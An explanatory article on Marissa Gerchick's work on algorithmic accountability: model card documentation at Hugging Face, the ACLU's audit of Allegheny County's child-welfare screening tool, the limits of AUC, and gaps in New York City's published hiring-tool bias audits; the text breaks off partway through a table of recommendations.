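# Marissa Gerchick on AI documentation, disclosure and access as means of accountability

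## Documenting models at Hugging Face and the call for binding rules, 2022

Marissa Gerchick is a data scientist at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a US civil-rights organisation. She studies software used to judge people, such as scores that flag families for investigation and tests that screen job applicants. In her published work, she argues that the builders and users of such software can be accountable to the public only if they publish documentation of its design and independent outsiders can test the algorithm and its data. She has written nearly all of this work with others, and some of the earliest was about documentation.

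Gerchick has a bachelor's degree in mathematical and computational science and a master's in management science and engineering, both from Stanford. According to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, where she was a fellow in 2022, she used statistical tools to analyse policy decisions at the Stanford Computational Policy Lab. As a TechCongress fellow, she worked for the US Senate Judiciary Committee's antitrust subcommittee. She also worked at Hugging Face, whose website, the Hub, lets anyone share and download machine-learning models. The ACLU now lists her as Data Science Manager and Algorithmic Justice Specialist on its technology team.

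### Basic concepts

An automated decision system is software that scores, ranks or selects people, or that advises an official or employer who does. Landlords, employers, courts, insurers and police use such systems, according to *Algorithmic Decision Making* (2026), a guide from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. Such a system is usually built around a model, a statistical rule that a computer has fitted to past data. The system also includes parts such as the cut-off above which a screening service reports a tenant as risky, and the instructions to whoever reads the score.

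In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet, a record of why and how its makers assembled it, what it contains and what uses suit it. The same year, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a short document that reports a trained model's intended uses, its limits and its test results under conditions relevant to those uses. The card for a face-detection model might give separate error rates for people with darker and lighter skin. Developers of commercial decision systems have also adopted the format. The consulting firm Aon's hiring tests, for example, have model cards. Unlike these documents, which describe a dataset or model, an algorithm audit tests a system against a stated standard, such as equal treatment of racial groups.

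The legal standard of disparate impact covers practices that look neutral but disadvantage a protected group, whatever the intent. A rejected applicant can rarely detect disparate impact from a single decision because it shows up when outcomes are compared by group, and the company that runs the system usually holds that data.

### The Model Card Guidebook

At Hugging Face, Gerchick worked with Ezi Ozoani and with Mitchell, the lead author of the 2018 proposal. In December 2022 the three published Hugging Face's *Model Card Guidebook*. They hoped that model cards could serve as "boundary objects", which groups with different backgrounds and aims can all use, so that developers, students, policymakers, ethicists and the people whom a model affects would consult the same document. They conceded that this was difficult, and described their work as a snapshot and one perspective among several.

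The work began with a survey, Hugging Face's *The Landscape of ML Documentation Tools*, which covers sixteen tools and sorts them by whether they describe data (datasheets, for example), models and methods (model cards), or whole systems. System cards, in the last group, explain how several models, datasets and pieces of ordinary software work together. The groups overlap, as the authors acknowledged, but the distinction matters for accountability because a person refused a flat has dealt with a system, while a model card covers only one component of it. The card may report the model's error rates in full and still omit the cut-off that a screening company chose later. The survey also includes "consumer labels", which Christin Seifert and colleagues designed in 2019 mainly for lay readers, including the people about whom decisions are made.

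The new template combined the headings that recurred in the cards of about 100 heavily downloaded models with the structure of the card for BLOOM, a large open language model. A companion tool let people write a card without programming and divide the sections among a team. The instructions in Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* assign the work to three roles. The developer supplies the training procedure and technical specifications, a project organiser supplies the model details and uses, and a "sociotechnic", a specialist in how technology and society interact, supplies the parts on bias and risks.

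Hugging Face's *User Studies* describes how the authors tried out the design by questioning eight people: two machine-learning engineers, a technology and regulatory lawyer, a developer advocate, a policy manager and AI researcher, a monetisation lead, an executive assistant and a research intern. Respondents ranked a card's sections by the order in which they would read them, the order in which they would write them, and how easy each was to write. "Bias, Risks and Limitations" came second in both orders, and respondents found it the hardest to write.

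The rankings call for some caution because respondents mostly said they would write the sections in the order the survey had listed them, and their reading order was similar. The second place may therefore partly reflect the questionnaire. The finding about difficulty is less affected by this, and the free-text answers in Hugging Face's *Appendix* are consistent with it. One respondent called good cards time-consuming to create, and another complained of empty ones. A third objected that cards hold so much information for different audiences that it is hard to explore one for a particular use, which is a direct complaint about the boundary-object idea. None of the eight took part as someone a model had judged, so although the study could guide a design, it could not show that one document serves everybody.

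Writers struggled most with the risk section, so the authors had the tool supply text for it. They collected passages on limitations and bias from existing cards, grouped them by type of model, and favoured wording that recurred in the cards of popular models. Users received text for the model type they specified, or a general default if they specified none. The authors wanted newcomers to produce a card easily and experienced writers to add more to theirs, and they reported that the number of cards rose as a result.

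The drawback is that default text makes a bias warning weaker evidence that anyone checked the model. If developers warn of bias only after looking for it, a warning is good evidence that somebody looked. A warning inserted by a tool is about equally likely to appear whether or not anybody looked, so it is almost no evidence that anyone examined this particular model. It may still be true of the model's type, and it may prompt a conscientious writer to investigate, but the published study does not report how many writers replaced or extended the default. The problem has since grown because researchers now have language models draft cards, as in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026), which extends the same doubt to every section.

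*Measuring Data* (Mitchell, Luccioni et al., December 2022) proposed that developers report measurements of a dataset alongside their written description of it. Gerchick, then an intern at Hugging Face, was one of its ten authors. The paper defines a data measurement as a quantity that describes a property of the data, is calculated from the data's composition, and consists of or derives from units such as words or pixels. It sorts existing measurements into distance, density, diversity, tendency (such as averages and spread) and association.

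Pointwise mutual information, for example, compares how often two terms occur together with how often they would do so by chance. Suppose "woman" appears in 10% of a dataset's image captions and "smile" in 5%. If the terms were independent, both would appear in 0.5% of captions. If both appear in 2%, the measure is log₂(0.02 ÷ 0.005) = 2, meaning that the pair is four times as common as chance predicts. A developer can put that number in a datasheet, and anyone with the data can recompute it, which isn't possible with a sentence about "possible bias". According to the paper, many measurements depend on a second model with biases of its own, and numbers without context can lend an "undeserved veneer of objectivity" to incomplete evaluations. Checking a number also requires the data, which a company may not release.

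### What later studies of model cards found

Writing a model card remained voluntary. Hugging Face tells learners in its *LLM Course documentation* that cards "are not a requirement when publishing models". *Model Card Analysis on the Hugging Face Hub*, a study published on a researcher's personal website, found that cards grew longer from mid-2023, though it leaves open whether the guidebook and its tool caused this.

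Because length is a poor guide to content, Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues (2025) examined the content of model documentation directly in *Responsible AI in the OSS*. In June 2024 they found 456,545 models ready for use on the Hub. Developers had reported some evaluation for 15.9% of them and had documented risks or limitations for 2.2%. The researchers excluded placeholder sentences such as "More information needed" from the count, along with a stock line that users should know about the model's risks. They then found far less risk documentation than an earlier large study had reported. The concern about default text therefore matters in practice, although the researchers traced the placeholders to software libraries that create cards automatically and did not examine the guidebook's own writing tool.

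They then analysed 7,092 open-source projects with known size and training data (the abstract gives 7,902, apparently with two digits transposed). Controlling for team size, popularity and other traits, they found that projects with a reported evaluation had about 2.5 times the odds of having documented risks. Careful developers probably do both, so the association does not show that testing leads to disclosure.

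Of these projects, 789 had entered the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models by accuracy. Among them, each standard deviation increase in accuracy was associated with 53% lower odds of risk documentation. The 789 are all the entrants in the sample, including weak ones, although the abstract describes them as high performers. Only 8.7% of them, or about 69 projects, had any risk documentation, which is few for a regression with more than twenty predictors. The pattern is therefore only suggestive evidence of what competition rewards.

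Developers of medical and financial models documented risks no more often than other developers did, despite the higher stakes. Individuals contributed 87.6% of the usable models, mostly without collaborators, so most projects had no one to fill the template's role of sociotechnic.

Other studies report much higher figures for risk information. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) graded each topic in 100 Hugging Face cards as detailed, merely mentioned or absent. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used a tool that extracts documentation into machine-readable fields.

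| Study | Models examined | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chakraborti and colleagues | 456,545 usable models | Risk or limitation text, placeholders removed | 2.2% |
| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 models with over 100 downloads | A filled field for technical limitations | 16.7% |
| Mamirov and colleagues | 100 cards | Any mention of bias and fairness | About 60% |
| Chae and colleagues | 500 most-downloaded open-weight models | Any safety-specific field | 75.2% |

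Much of the spread comes from which models each team chose and how little text it accepted as documentation. The two highest figures also include sections with little substance. Chae and colleagues found that safety sections often consist of general disclaimers, such as a warning that a model may generate harmful content, and don't describe the underlying tests or failures. Mamirov and colleagues found architecture and evaluation metrics in over 90% of cards, but the treatment of bias and safety was often superficial. Three years after the new template, they also counted 97 different headings for information about usage. Erfan and colleagues' figures, by contrast, may be too low. Their extraction tool found a statement of intended use for none of the 97,940 models, but *Learning From the Best* (2026) reports explicit sections on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of 18 popular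 cards, so the tool probably missed some statements.

User demand might improve documentation where developers' goodwill has not, if users prefer well-documented models and developers respond. The evidence is mixed. Chae and colleagues found practically no relation between a model's downloads and the depth of its governance documentation, while *AdaQE-CG* (2026) reports that more popular models have more complete cards. Both findings can hold, because Chae and colleagues compared only models that were already very popular and counted safety-related terms, whereas *AdaQE-CG* scores completeness with equal weight on every field, so a popular model can have a full card with a thin risk section.

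### The December 2022 article

Two weeks before the guidebook's launch, Gerchick published *The Federal Government Should Not Waste the Opportunity to Address Algorithmic Discrimination* (2022) on the ACLU's website as sole author. She argued that relying on companies' voluntary efforts "has not been and will not be sufficient". The article concerns companies that build or deploy automated decision systems, a much narrower group than the uploaders on the Hub, and one whose products do more direct harm. She pointed out that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to evaluate job applicants and that 90% of landlords use screening services. Errors in tenant screening, she wrote, disproportionately shut out Black and Latino renters, and people often do not know that such a system has assessed them.

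Gerchick asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, for binding rules. The FTC had invited comments on commercial surveillance and data security, and the ACLU (2022) had argued in its submission that the resulting rules can and should address algorithmic discrimination. In her article, Gerchick argued that companies should have to evaluate a system's risks before building it and continuously once it is in use, and engage with the people it affects. Independent external auditors would carry out the assessments, with "meaningful access to internal company systems under appropriate privacy controls". She wrote that companies "can and should" retire a tool if an evaluation reveals a potential for bias.

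Discrimination in hiring, housing and lending was already illegal, but Upturn (2022), a nonprofit that works on technology and civil rights, argued in its own comment to the FTC that existing civil-rights laws do not require companies to take comprehensive steps to measure and redress algorithmic discrimination. A company that never measures its outcomes by group may break the law without anyone finding out, including the company itself. Gerchick maintained that the FTC could write its rules without violating the Constitution's free-speech clause or Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for their users' content, either of which companies might cite against such requirements. Gerchick left the legal argument to the ACLU's comment.

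The later studies of model cards support her doubt about voluntary disclosure, at least by analogy, since most of the models they cover do not judge people. They also suggest why she asked for auditors and not just compulsory documents. Developers could easily use stock text to satisfy a rule that required only a section on risks, but an auditor with access to the system could compare that text with what the system does. Her article does not specify which tests the auditors should run, who should choose and pay them, or how much of their findings the public should see. All of these became practical questions under New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023.

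## What outside access revealed about a child-welfare screening tool, 2021–2023

In December 2022, Gerchick called for auditors with access to companies' internal systems. The ACLU already had that kind of access to one government system. By July 2021, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had given the ACLU, at its request, data and model weights from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST), a risk score that helps the county's call screeners decide which reports of child neglect to investigate.

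The ACLU analysed them with the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a nonprofit whose statistical work has been used by truth commissions. Gerchick wrote the resulting ACLU audit, *The Devil is in the Details* (2023), with Anjana Samant, Noam Shemtov, Kath Xu, Sophie Beiers, Ana Gutierrez, Aaron Horowitz, Tobi Jegede and Tarak Shah. In *The Allegheny Family Screening Tool's Overestimation of Utility and Risk* (2023), a later article in the magazine Logic(s), the same team noted that US agencies investigate the families of more than three million children a year and close most cases without finding maltreatment. Families describe the investigations as frightening and invasive.

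### How the tool works

The county introduced the AFST in August 2016. State law requires the county to investigate reports of abuse and severe neglect, so screeners use the tool's score only for the remaining reports, most of which allege neglect. For each child in a report, a statistical model estimates the probability that a court will order the child's removal from home within two years. The model uses county records about the children and adults involved, including earlier reports and records from jail, juvenile probation and behavioural health. HRDAG's *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool* lists race among the inputs, but *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) states that the model does not use race. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped build the tool.

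The software converts each probability into a score from 1 to 20. To set the scale, the developers divided records from 2010 to 2014 into twenty equal groups, so a score of 20 means that a child's estimated probability falls within the top 5% of those records. Fewer than half of the children with that score are later removed from their homes, so even the highest score doesn't mean that removal is likely.

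Screeners see one result for the whole household. If any child scores 18 or more and at least one is under 16, the "high-risk protocol" applies, and the county investigates unless a supervisor overrides the default. If every score is 12 or lower and every child is at least 7, the software recommends no investigation. In other cases, the screener sees the highest score among the children and decides.

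### What the county had published and what it handed over

Much of this was already public. The county had published an ethical review and two evaluations. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) lists the model's weighted variables in an appendix. Virginia Eubanks (2018), a prominent critic of the tool, praised the department's willingness to speak with her and provide key information.

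The developers were also candid about one of the thresholds they used to select variables. In a footnote to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2017), which the auditors quote, they called it "rather arbitrary" and said they had found it by "trial and error". The footnote shows that the threshold could have been different, but not which families would then have received different scores. The published weights are only slightly more informative, since they show how much a jail record adds to a score, but not how many families have such a record, how that number varies by race, or whether the model would predict as well without it.

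The county gave the auditors de-identified data on referrals from 2010 to 2014 (about 800 variables per record), the weights of several versions of the model, and three months of live data from early 2021. With these, they could recalculate scores under a different rule, or remove some variables and retrain the model. They argued that design choices in such a tool are policy decisions, because these choices change how a government treats families, but that developers make them without the public debate a policy would receive.

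Most of the analysis concerns the version in use in July 2021, which the auditors called version 2.1. By the time they published, the county was using their version 3. The auditors had information about version 3's weights and design but no training or live data for it, so their figures are for version 2.1. They believed that several of the same design choices still applied.

### One score for a household

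The auditors illustrate household scoring with an imaginary family whose three children, aged 5, 10 and 15, score 5, 10 and 18. The 5-year-old is the alleged victim. The software could show the screener all three scores, only the 5-year-old's score, or only the highest score in the household. Under the county's protocol, the screener sees no number, only a "high-risk" label based on the 15-year-old's score. That score triggers an investigation by default, even though the report is about the 5-year-old, whose score is low.

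The county has a reason to look beyond the alleged victim, because its staff must assess every child on a referral and its documentation describes the choice of which child to list as the victim as "somewhat arbitrary". But the policy of assessing every child doesn't require the software to reduce three scores to one label.

Using the household's maximum score also makes high scores more common. In the reference data, 15% of children score from 18 to 20. If siblings' scores were independent, a family with three children would have a 39% chance (1 − 0.85³) of at least one score in that range. Siblings share much of their family's history, so the real increase is smaller.

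In the test data, the protocol would have labelled 33% of Black households and 20% of non-Black households high risk. The auditors, like the county, counted a household as Black if the records listed anyone on the referral as Black. For children's individual scores, the two groups had similar shares at every score except 1 and 20. Differences in family size do not explain the gap, since Black households had higher average scores than non-Black households with the same number of children.

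Black children may also have a higher actual rate of removal, so a gap in labels does not prove that the model overestimates their risk. But removal is a decision of the child-welfare system, and the tool influences which families enter that system. The auditors therefore declined to judge whether the tool was "fair". They did show that its reported performance depended on a similar choice, whether to test results for individuals or for households. The developers had generally tested individual scores against individual outcomes, but screeners receive one result per household. When the auditors tested household results, they sometimes found more false positives and larger racial differences in performance.

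### Probation and behavioural-health records

A juvenile-probation record can raise a household's score however old the case is. Among Black households, 27% included someone with such a record, compared with 9% of non-Black households. The auditors retrained the model without the probation data and compared the two versions by AUC (area under the curve), the measure the developers had used to choose their model. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random child who was removed from home above a random child who was not. It fell from 0.739 to 0.737, or about two more mistakes in every 1,000 such comparisons. The share of families with a probation history whom the tool labelled high risk would have fallen by over 10%.

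Version 2.1 also used three variables from the county's behavioural-health records: whether the alleged victim had any history there, whether the alleged perpetrator did, and how recently a parent with such a history had used the services. The auditors found people whose data differed only in whether the alleged perpetrator had a history. Scores were up to three points higher when the perpetrator had one, enough to move a child from 15 to the high-risk threshold of 18. Retraining without the behavioural-health data lowered the AUC by less than 0.01. The records come from public agencies and probably omit parents who pay for private treatment, so children whose parents have the same condition can score differently because only one parent used a public service.

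### Permanent markers

Some variables, which the developers call "ever-in" variables, record whether a person has ever appeared in a particular county system. The auditors found them unevenly distributed by race.

| Marker for anyone in the household | Black households | Non-Black households |
|---|---|---|
| Ever in juvenile probation | 27% | 9% |
| Ever in the county jail | 65% | 40% |
| Ever eligible for at least one listed public benefit | 97% | 80% |

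The jail marker applies regardless of the charge or whether the person was convicted. The benefits marker applies even to families who were eligible but never used the benefit. A parent can never remove either marker, even by finding work or completing treatment, so the markers limit what the auditors call recourse, a person's ability to understand and challenge a decision. Recourse was already weak because many families may not know that the tool exists, and screeners do not see the values behind a score, so they cannot tell a family exactly what raised it.

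Without the ever-in variables, the AUC was again 0.737. Among referrals with records for five or more people, the tool would have recommended investigating 47.4% of Black households and 30% of non-Black households, a gap of 17.4 percentage points. Retraining without these variables reduced the gap modestly, to 15.6 points. Recourse is therefore a stronger argument against them than disparity.

In a plain-language summary published by the ACLU of Florida, the ACLU said the county could have built the tool in ways that may have been less discriminatory, with no meaningful loss of "accuracy" as the developers defined it. The retrained models support that claim when accuracy is measured by AUC, but a nearly unchanged AUC does not guarantee equally good decisions about which families to label high risk.

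### What AUC leaves out

Suppose two models each rank ten families from lowest to highest risk. Five of the families later have a child removed (R) and five do not (N). Pairing each R with each N gives 25 pairs, and a model's AUC is the share of those pairs in which it ranks the R family as higher risk.

| | Ranking, lowest to highest | Correct pairs | AUC | Correct decisions at best cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
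| Model 1 | N N N R N R N R R R | 22 of 25 | 0.88 | 8 of 10 |
| Model 2 | N N N N R R R R N R | 21 of 25 | 0.84 | 9 of 10 |

Model 1 has the higher AUC, but an agency that had to divide the families into two groups would make fewer mistakes with Model 2. The rankings come from *The Misuse of AUC* (2023), by Kweku Kwegyir-Aggrey, Gerchick, Malika Mohan, Aaron Horowitz and Suresh Venkatasubramanian. They argued that every cut-off implies a judgement about the relative harm of different errors, in this case investigating a family needlessly and missing a child in danger. AUC summarises performance across all possible cut-offs, so it contains no such judgement. An agency that defends a tool by its AUC can therefore leave an important policy decision unexplained. A model card that followed the Model Card Guidebook's template could omit the same explanation if it reported only the AUC.

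Their main example is PATTERN, which the US Department of Justice uses to estimate whether people in federal prisons will be rearrested or return to custody after release. It sorts them into four risk levels, which affect whether they can earn credits towards earlier release. In 2019 the tool's creators called it "15% more predictive" than other tools because its AUC was roughly 15% higher than their average. In 2020 the department described it as racially neutral, citing nearly equal AUCs for different racial groups. Yet the department has changed the cut-offs between risk levels several times, partly to reduce racial disparities. Moving a cut-off changes who can earn credits but doesn't change the AUC. The department has since acknowledged that AUC does not measure the accuracy of the high-risk category, but it still cites AUC in support of the tool.

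The same argument limits the ACLU's audit. Removing the probation data lowered AUC by 0.002, but the resulting model might still be worse at identifying the households with the greatest risk, where the high-risk protocol applies. The auditors said they used AUC, the developers' preferred measure, without endorsing it. On that measure, the developers cannot justify the probation data as a way to improve prediction.

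In 2024 Ryan Baker and four colleagues, some of whom have built prediction tools for schools, published a reply, *On Fixing the Right Problems in Predictive Analytics*. They agreed that no one should choose a model by a single number, but argued that this applies to every metric. They also objected, rightly, to judging AUC by how well it tracks accuracy, the share of correct decisions, because accuracy is misleading when an outcome is rare. About one in eight children in the AFST's test sample were removed from their homes, so a model that flagged nobody would be about 87% accurate but useless. Its AUC would be 0.5, no better than chance.

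Other parts of the reply are weaker. Baker and colleagues wrote that accuracy has no closed-form confidence interval, but accuracy is a proportion, and proportions have standard formulas for confidence intervals. They also read the original paper as apparently calling for an end to AUC, but Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues had advised developers to choose measures suited to the task, "which may or may not include AUC".

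AUC measures how well a model ranks cases across the whole scale. This is useful for a tool like the AFST, because many screeners see a score and use their own judgement, and the county may later move its cut-offs. The argument about policy still holds, however, because the county also attaches a default investigation to a score of 18. To justify that cut-off, the county has to report the errors at 18 and explain why they are acceptable. Cut-offs raise a similar problem in hiring audits.

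### The county's case and the effect on racial disparities

The county compares the AFST with the unaided judgement it replaced. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), screeners could already consult the same records before the tool was introduced, but could not review them efficiently. They investigated almost half of the lowest-risk cases and dismissed one in four of the highest-risk ones. Risk here is probably defined by the model's own scores. If so, these figures show how often screeners' decisions differed from what the scores would have suggested, not how often the screeners were wrong.

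The auditors quote a response in which the county called the AFST "more accurate" and "inherently more transparent" than its earlier decision process. The transparency claim has some merit, because the auditors could retrain the model to ignore probation records and then compare thousands of decisions, which nobody can do with a human screener. But outsiders could run this test only after the county released the data, and the tool was less transparent to its users. The department's own review cites interviews in which screeners did not know which data the score used or how the model weighted them.

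The county also stresses that people make the final decision. In an early study, supervisors overrode about a quarter of the default investigations. When a fault produced wrong scores during the tool's first year, screeners' decisions matched the correct scores more closely than the wrong ones on their screens. Investigators never see the score. But some screeners said they felt pressure to follow it.

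Overrides also affect racial disparity. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) found that the AFST's recommendations were more racially disparate than the workers' decisions. Rittenhouse and colleagues replied that using the tool alone is hypothetical, since the county never intended to use it without people. They instead compared decisions from before and after the county introduced the tool.

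Before the AFST, screeners were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving a White child. Rittenhouse and colleagues estimate that the tool narrowed this gap by 3.3 points overall and by 6 points among the highest-risk reports. They also estimate that it cut the racial gap in removals within three months by 1.7 points, or about half. That last estimate uses as a control group the reports that the county must by law investigate, and is statistically significant only at the 10% level. The overall screening gap widened again in later years, but the reduction among high-risk reports lasted.

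Two of these three authors built the tool and still work with the county, so evaluations by other people matter. Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince, whom the county contracted as independent evaluators, estimated a 32% reduction in the screening gap, according to the county's review. Eiermann (2024) studied 121 counties that used different tools, during investigations rather than at screening, in *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children*. After those counties adopted the tools, confirmed maltreatment fell among Black and Hispanic children but rose among poor children.

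The evidence that the AFST narrowed racial gaps is compatible with the audit. A tool can label Black households high risk more often than others and still lead to less unequal decisions than screeners made without it. The before-and-after studies show whether the county was right to replace its old process with this tool, but they did not test the question the audit raises, whether a version without probation data or permanent markers would have narrowed the gap further.

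The auditors asked the county for comment in January and February 2023 but had received none when they published. In its 2024 review, the department defends the tool at length but does not list the audit among the references. In October 2026, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* still described the AFST as in use.

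## What New York's published hiring audits left out, 2023–2025

Allegheny County chose to give the ACLU its data. Private employers rarely volunteer data about the software that screens their applicants, so in 2021 New York City passed Local Law 144, which requires some of them to publish audits. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster et al., 2024), no other jurisdiction in the world had required bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems.

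### What the law requires

The law covers employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" for hiring or promotion in the city. Every year they must have an independent auditor compare the tool's results by sex, race and combinations of the two. They must also post a summary of the audit on their website and tell candidates about the tool. A candidate may ask for a different process, but the employer need not offer one unless another law requires it. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

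The main statistic in these audits is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, US enforcement agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal laws against workplace discrimination, calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb". The ratio alone neither proves illegal discrimination nor rules it out. For tools that score applicants without selecting them, auditors replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median.

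Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.3 can comply by publishing it, without changing or retiring the tool. Other anti-discrimination laws still apply, but other agencies enforce them. Gerchick went further in December 2022, when she called for external audits and wanted companies to act on the findings.

In *Why Meaningful Algorithm Auditing is Key to Protecting Civil Rights in the Digital Age* (2023), Gerchick and Olga Akselrod, a senior staff attorney at the ACLU, warned that companies can game a weak audit or treat it as box-ticking, and that the audit may then legitimise a discriminatory tool. They wrote that a good audit measures a tool's failures as well as its successes, and compares people by race, sex, age, disability and combinations of these. It should use data that reflect how employers actually use the tool, and the auditor should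 be independent of whoever built or deployed it. Local Law 144 requires an independent auditor, but it omits age and disability, and its rules on data are loose. Gerchick and Akselrod had found only about a dozen audits when they wrote.

### Collecting the audits

Gerchick then studied the audits systematically with Ro Encarnación, Cole Tanigawa-Lau, Lena Armstrong, Ana Gutiérrez and Danaé Metaxa. The city keeps no public register of audits, so the six researchers spent hundreds of hours searching careers pages, job advertisements, privacy policies and auditors' websites. Some employers replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address, so the team saved permanent copies, and the ACLU and its New York affiliate listed the audits in a public tracker.

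By early November 2024 the team had 44 reports containing 116 audits, counting the results for one tool and one type of job in one year as one audit. They had found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, or roughly ten. Gerchick had pointed out in 2022 that nearly all Fortune 500 companies use software to evaluate applicants, although the law doesn't cover all such software. The team found 25 reports from 2023 but a 2024 successor for only 13, even though the law bars employers from using a tool whose last audit is more than a year old. Some of the other employers may have stopped using their tools.

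In 86% of the audits, the researchers could not find the date when the employer first used the tool, although the law requires that date. In 62%, they could not tell which jobs the tool was for.

### What the ratios showed

More than half of the audits (53%) contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex combined. When the researchers counted each breakdown of a tool's results (by sex, by race, or by both) separately, 23% of the breakdowns contained a low ratio. In 41% of those, the tool selected a non-White group at less than four-fifths of the rate for a White group. The rest showed no clear pattern.

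Wright and colleagues had found that only nine of 386 ratios, or about 2%, were below 0.8 in 13 distinct reports from 2023. That figure is a share of ratios, while the 53% is the share of audits with at least one low ratio, so the two aren't directly comparable. A complete audit has up to 23 ratios (two for sex, seven for race and fourteen for the combinations), and one low ratio is enough to include it in the 53%. The nine low ratios could likewise be spread across most of the 13 reports.

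The 53% probably includes some low ratios that arose by chance. The law has auditors compare every group with whichever group the tool selected most, and the highest of seven rates is likely to be high partly through luck, especially if the group is small. One auditor made a related complaint to Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), who interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work*. The auditor said that traditional analyses of discrimination fix the comparison before anyone looks at the data, and that choosing it afterwards undermines the statistics. The law lets auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, which avoids some unreliable ratios but often leaves Native Hawaiian and American Indian applicants with no published result.

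### Pooled data, invented data and the median

An auditor may combine data from several employers that use the same tool. Suppose the tool advances 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women at one company, so women advance at 0.6 times the men's rate. At a second company, it advances 50 of 100 men and 60 of 100 women. In the combined data, it advances 100 of 200 men and 90 of 200 women, a ratio of 0.9. Both companies can publish that ratio, which hides the disparity at the first company from its applicants. A Stanford study that Dunham (2026) described in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* likewise found that tools can pass bias audits and still discriminate by race and role.

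According to Wright and colleagues, an employer that relies on pooled data has to contribute its own. But Gerchick and colleagues found that readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that had posted the audit, and wrote that in theory it could be very little or even none. They also found what appeared to be the same results in audits posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington. DCI Consulting Group had conducted all of these audits, which covered tools from the vendor HireVue. Pooling is legal and could explain the duplicates, but the audits did not make clear which results were shared or why.

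If an employer has too little real data, the auditor may use "test data" instead. Only 16% of the reports used test data, but some did so in ways that made the audit meaningless. In at least one case, a random-number function generated the applicants' scores. Random scores have no connection with race or sex, so with enough of them every group will score above the median about equally often, and the ratios will be close to 1 however the real tool behaves. In an audit of HackerRank's image-analysis tool, the test data produced identical selection rates for every group.

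The median is a poor standard even with real data, because employers choose their own cut-offs. If 100 men and 100 women take a test, and 52 men and 48 women score above the median, the women's ratio is 0.92. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and these are 14 men and 6 women, the ratio is 0.43. The median comparison doesn't show this gap because, like AUC, it doesn't use the employer's actual cut-off.

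### Applicants of unknown race or sex

In 83% of the audits, the tool had assessed some applicants whose race or sex the auditor did not know. In several audits, these applicants far outnumbered the rest. The law requires auditors to report the number of such applicants but excludes them from the ratios.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much difference these applicants could make. Suppose a tool selected *s* of the *n* applicants known to belong to a group, and that the audit also covers *u* applicants whose group is unknown. If all the unknown applicants belonged to this group, its true selection rate would lie between two bounds:

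*s* ÷ (*n* + *u*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (*s* + *u*) ÷ (*n* + *u*)

The lower bound is a group's selection rate if the tool rejected all the unknown applicants, and the upper bound is the rate if it selected all of them. Dividing each bound by the selection rate of the most selected group gives a range for the impact ratio.

Take the earlier example, in which the tool advanced 40 of 100 women and men had a rate of 0.5, and add 50 applicants of unknown sex. The women's rate could be as low as 40 ÷ 150 = 0.27 or as high as 90 ÷ 150 = 0.6. Their impact ratio therefore lies between 0.53 and 1.2, so the published 0.8 is compatible with a large disadvantage for women or with an advantage. (The method leaves the men's rate at 0.5. If some of the 50 could be men, that rate would change too, and the range would widen slightly, to between 0.52 and 1.30.)

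On this worst-case assumption, 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8. Gerchick and her coauthors acknowledged that the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they instead divided them among the groups in the same proportions as the known applicants, the share fell to 28%. That figure is still pessimistic, because it uses the lower bound, which assumes the tool rejected every unknown applicant. If the unknown applicants in each group had fared as the known ones did, the published ratios would be correct. Both percentages therefore measure the uncertainty in the audits and don't estimate how many tools discriminate.

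The law does not require it, but auditors could easily narrow the range by reporting how many of the unknown applicants the tool selected. If the tool had selected none of the 50 in the example, the women's ratio would be at most 0.8 with the men's rate at 0.5.

Despite these gaps, some companies drew sweeping conclusions. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", though the public version did not give the number of applicants in each group. A dashboard based only on test data marked every result green for a Beamery tool. The auditor BABL AI declared that an Eightfold tool had "passed" various standards in audits that lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. These are examples of what Gerchick and Akselrod warned about in 2023, although nobody has measured whether such statements persuaded employers or applicants.

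### Ten recommendations

Gerchick and colleagues made ten recommendations for future audit laws. They fall into four groups by purpose.

| Purpose | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Finding audits | A central public register and a standard web address; a duty to keep old audits available |
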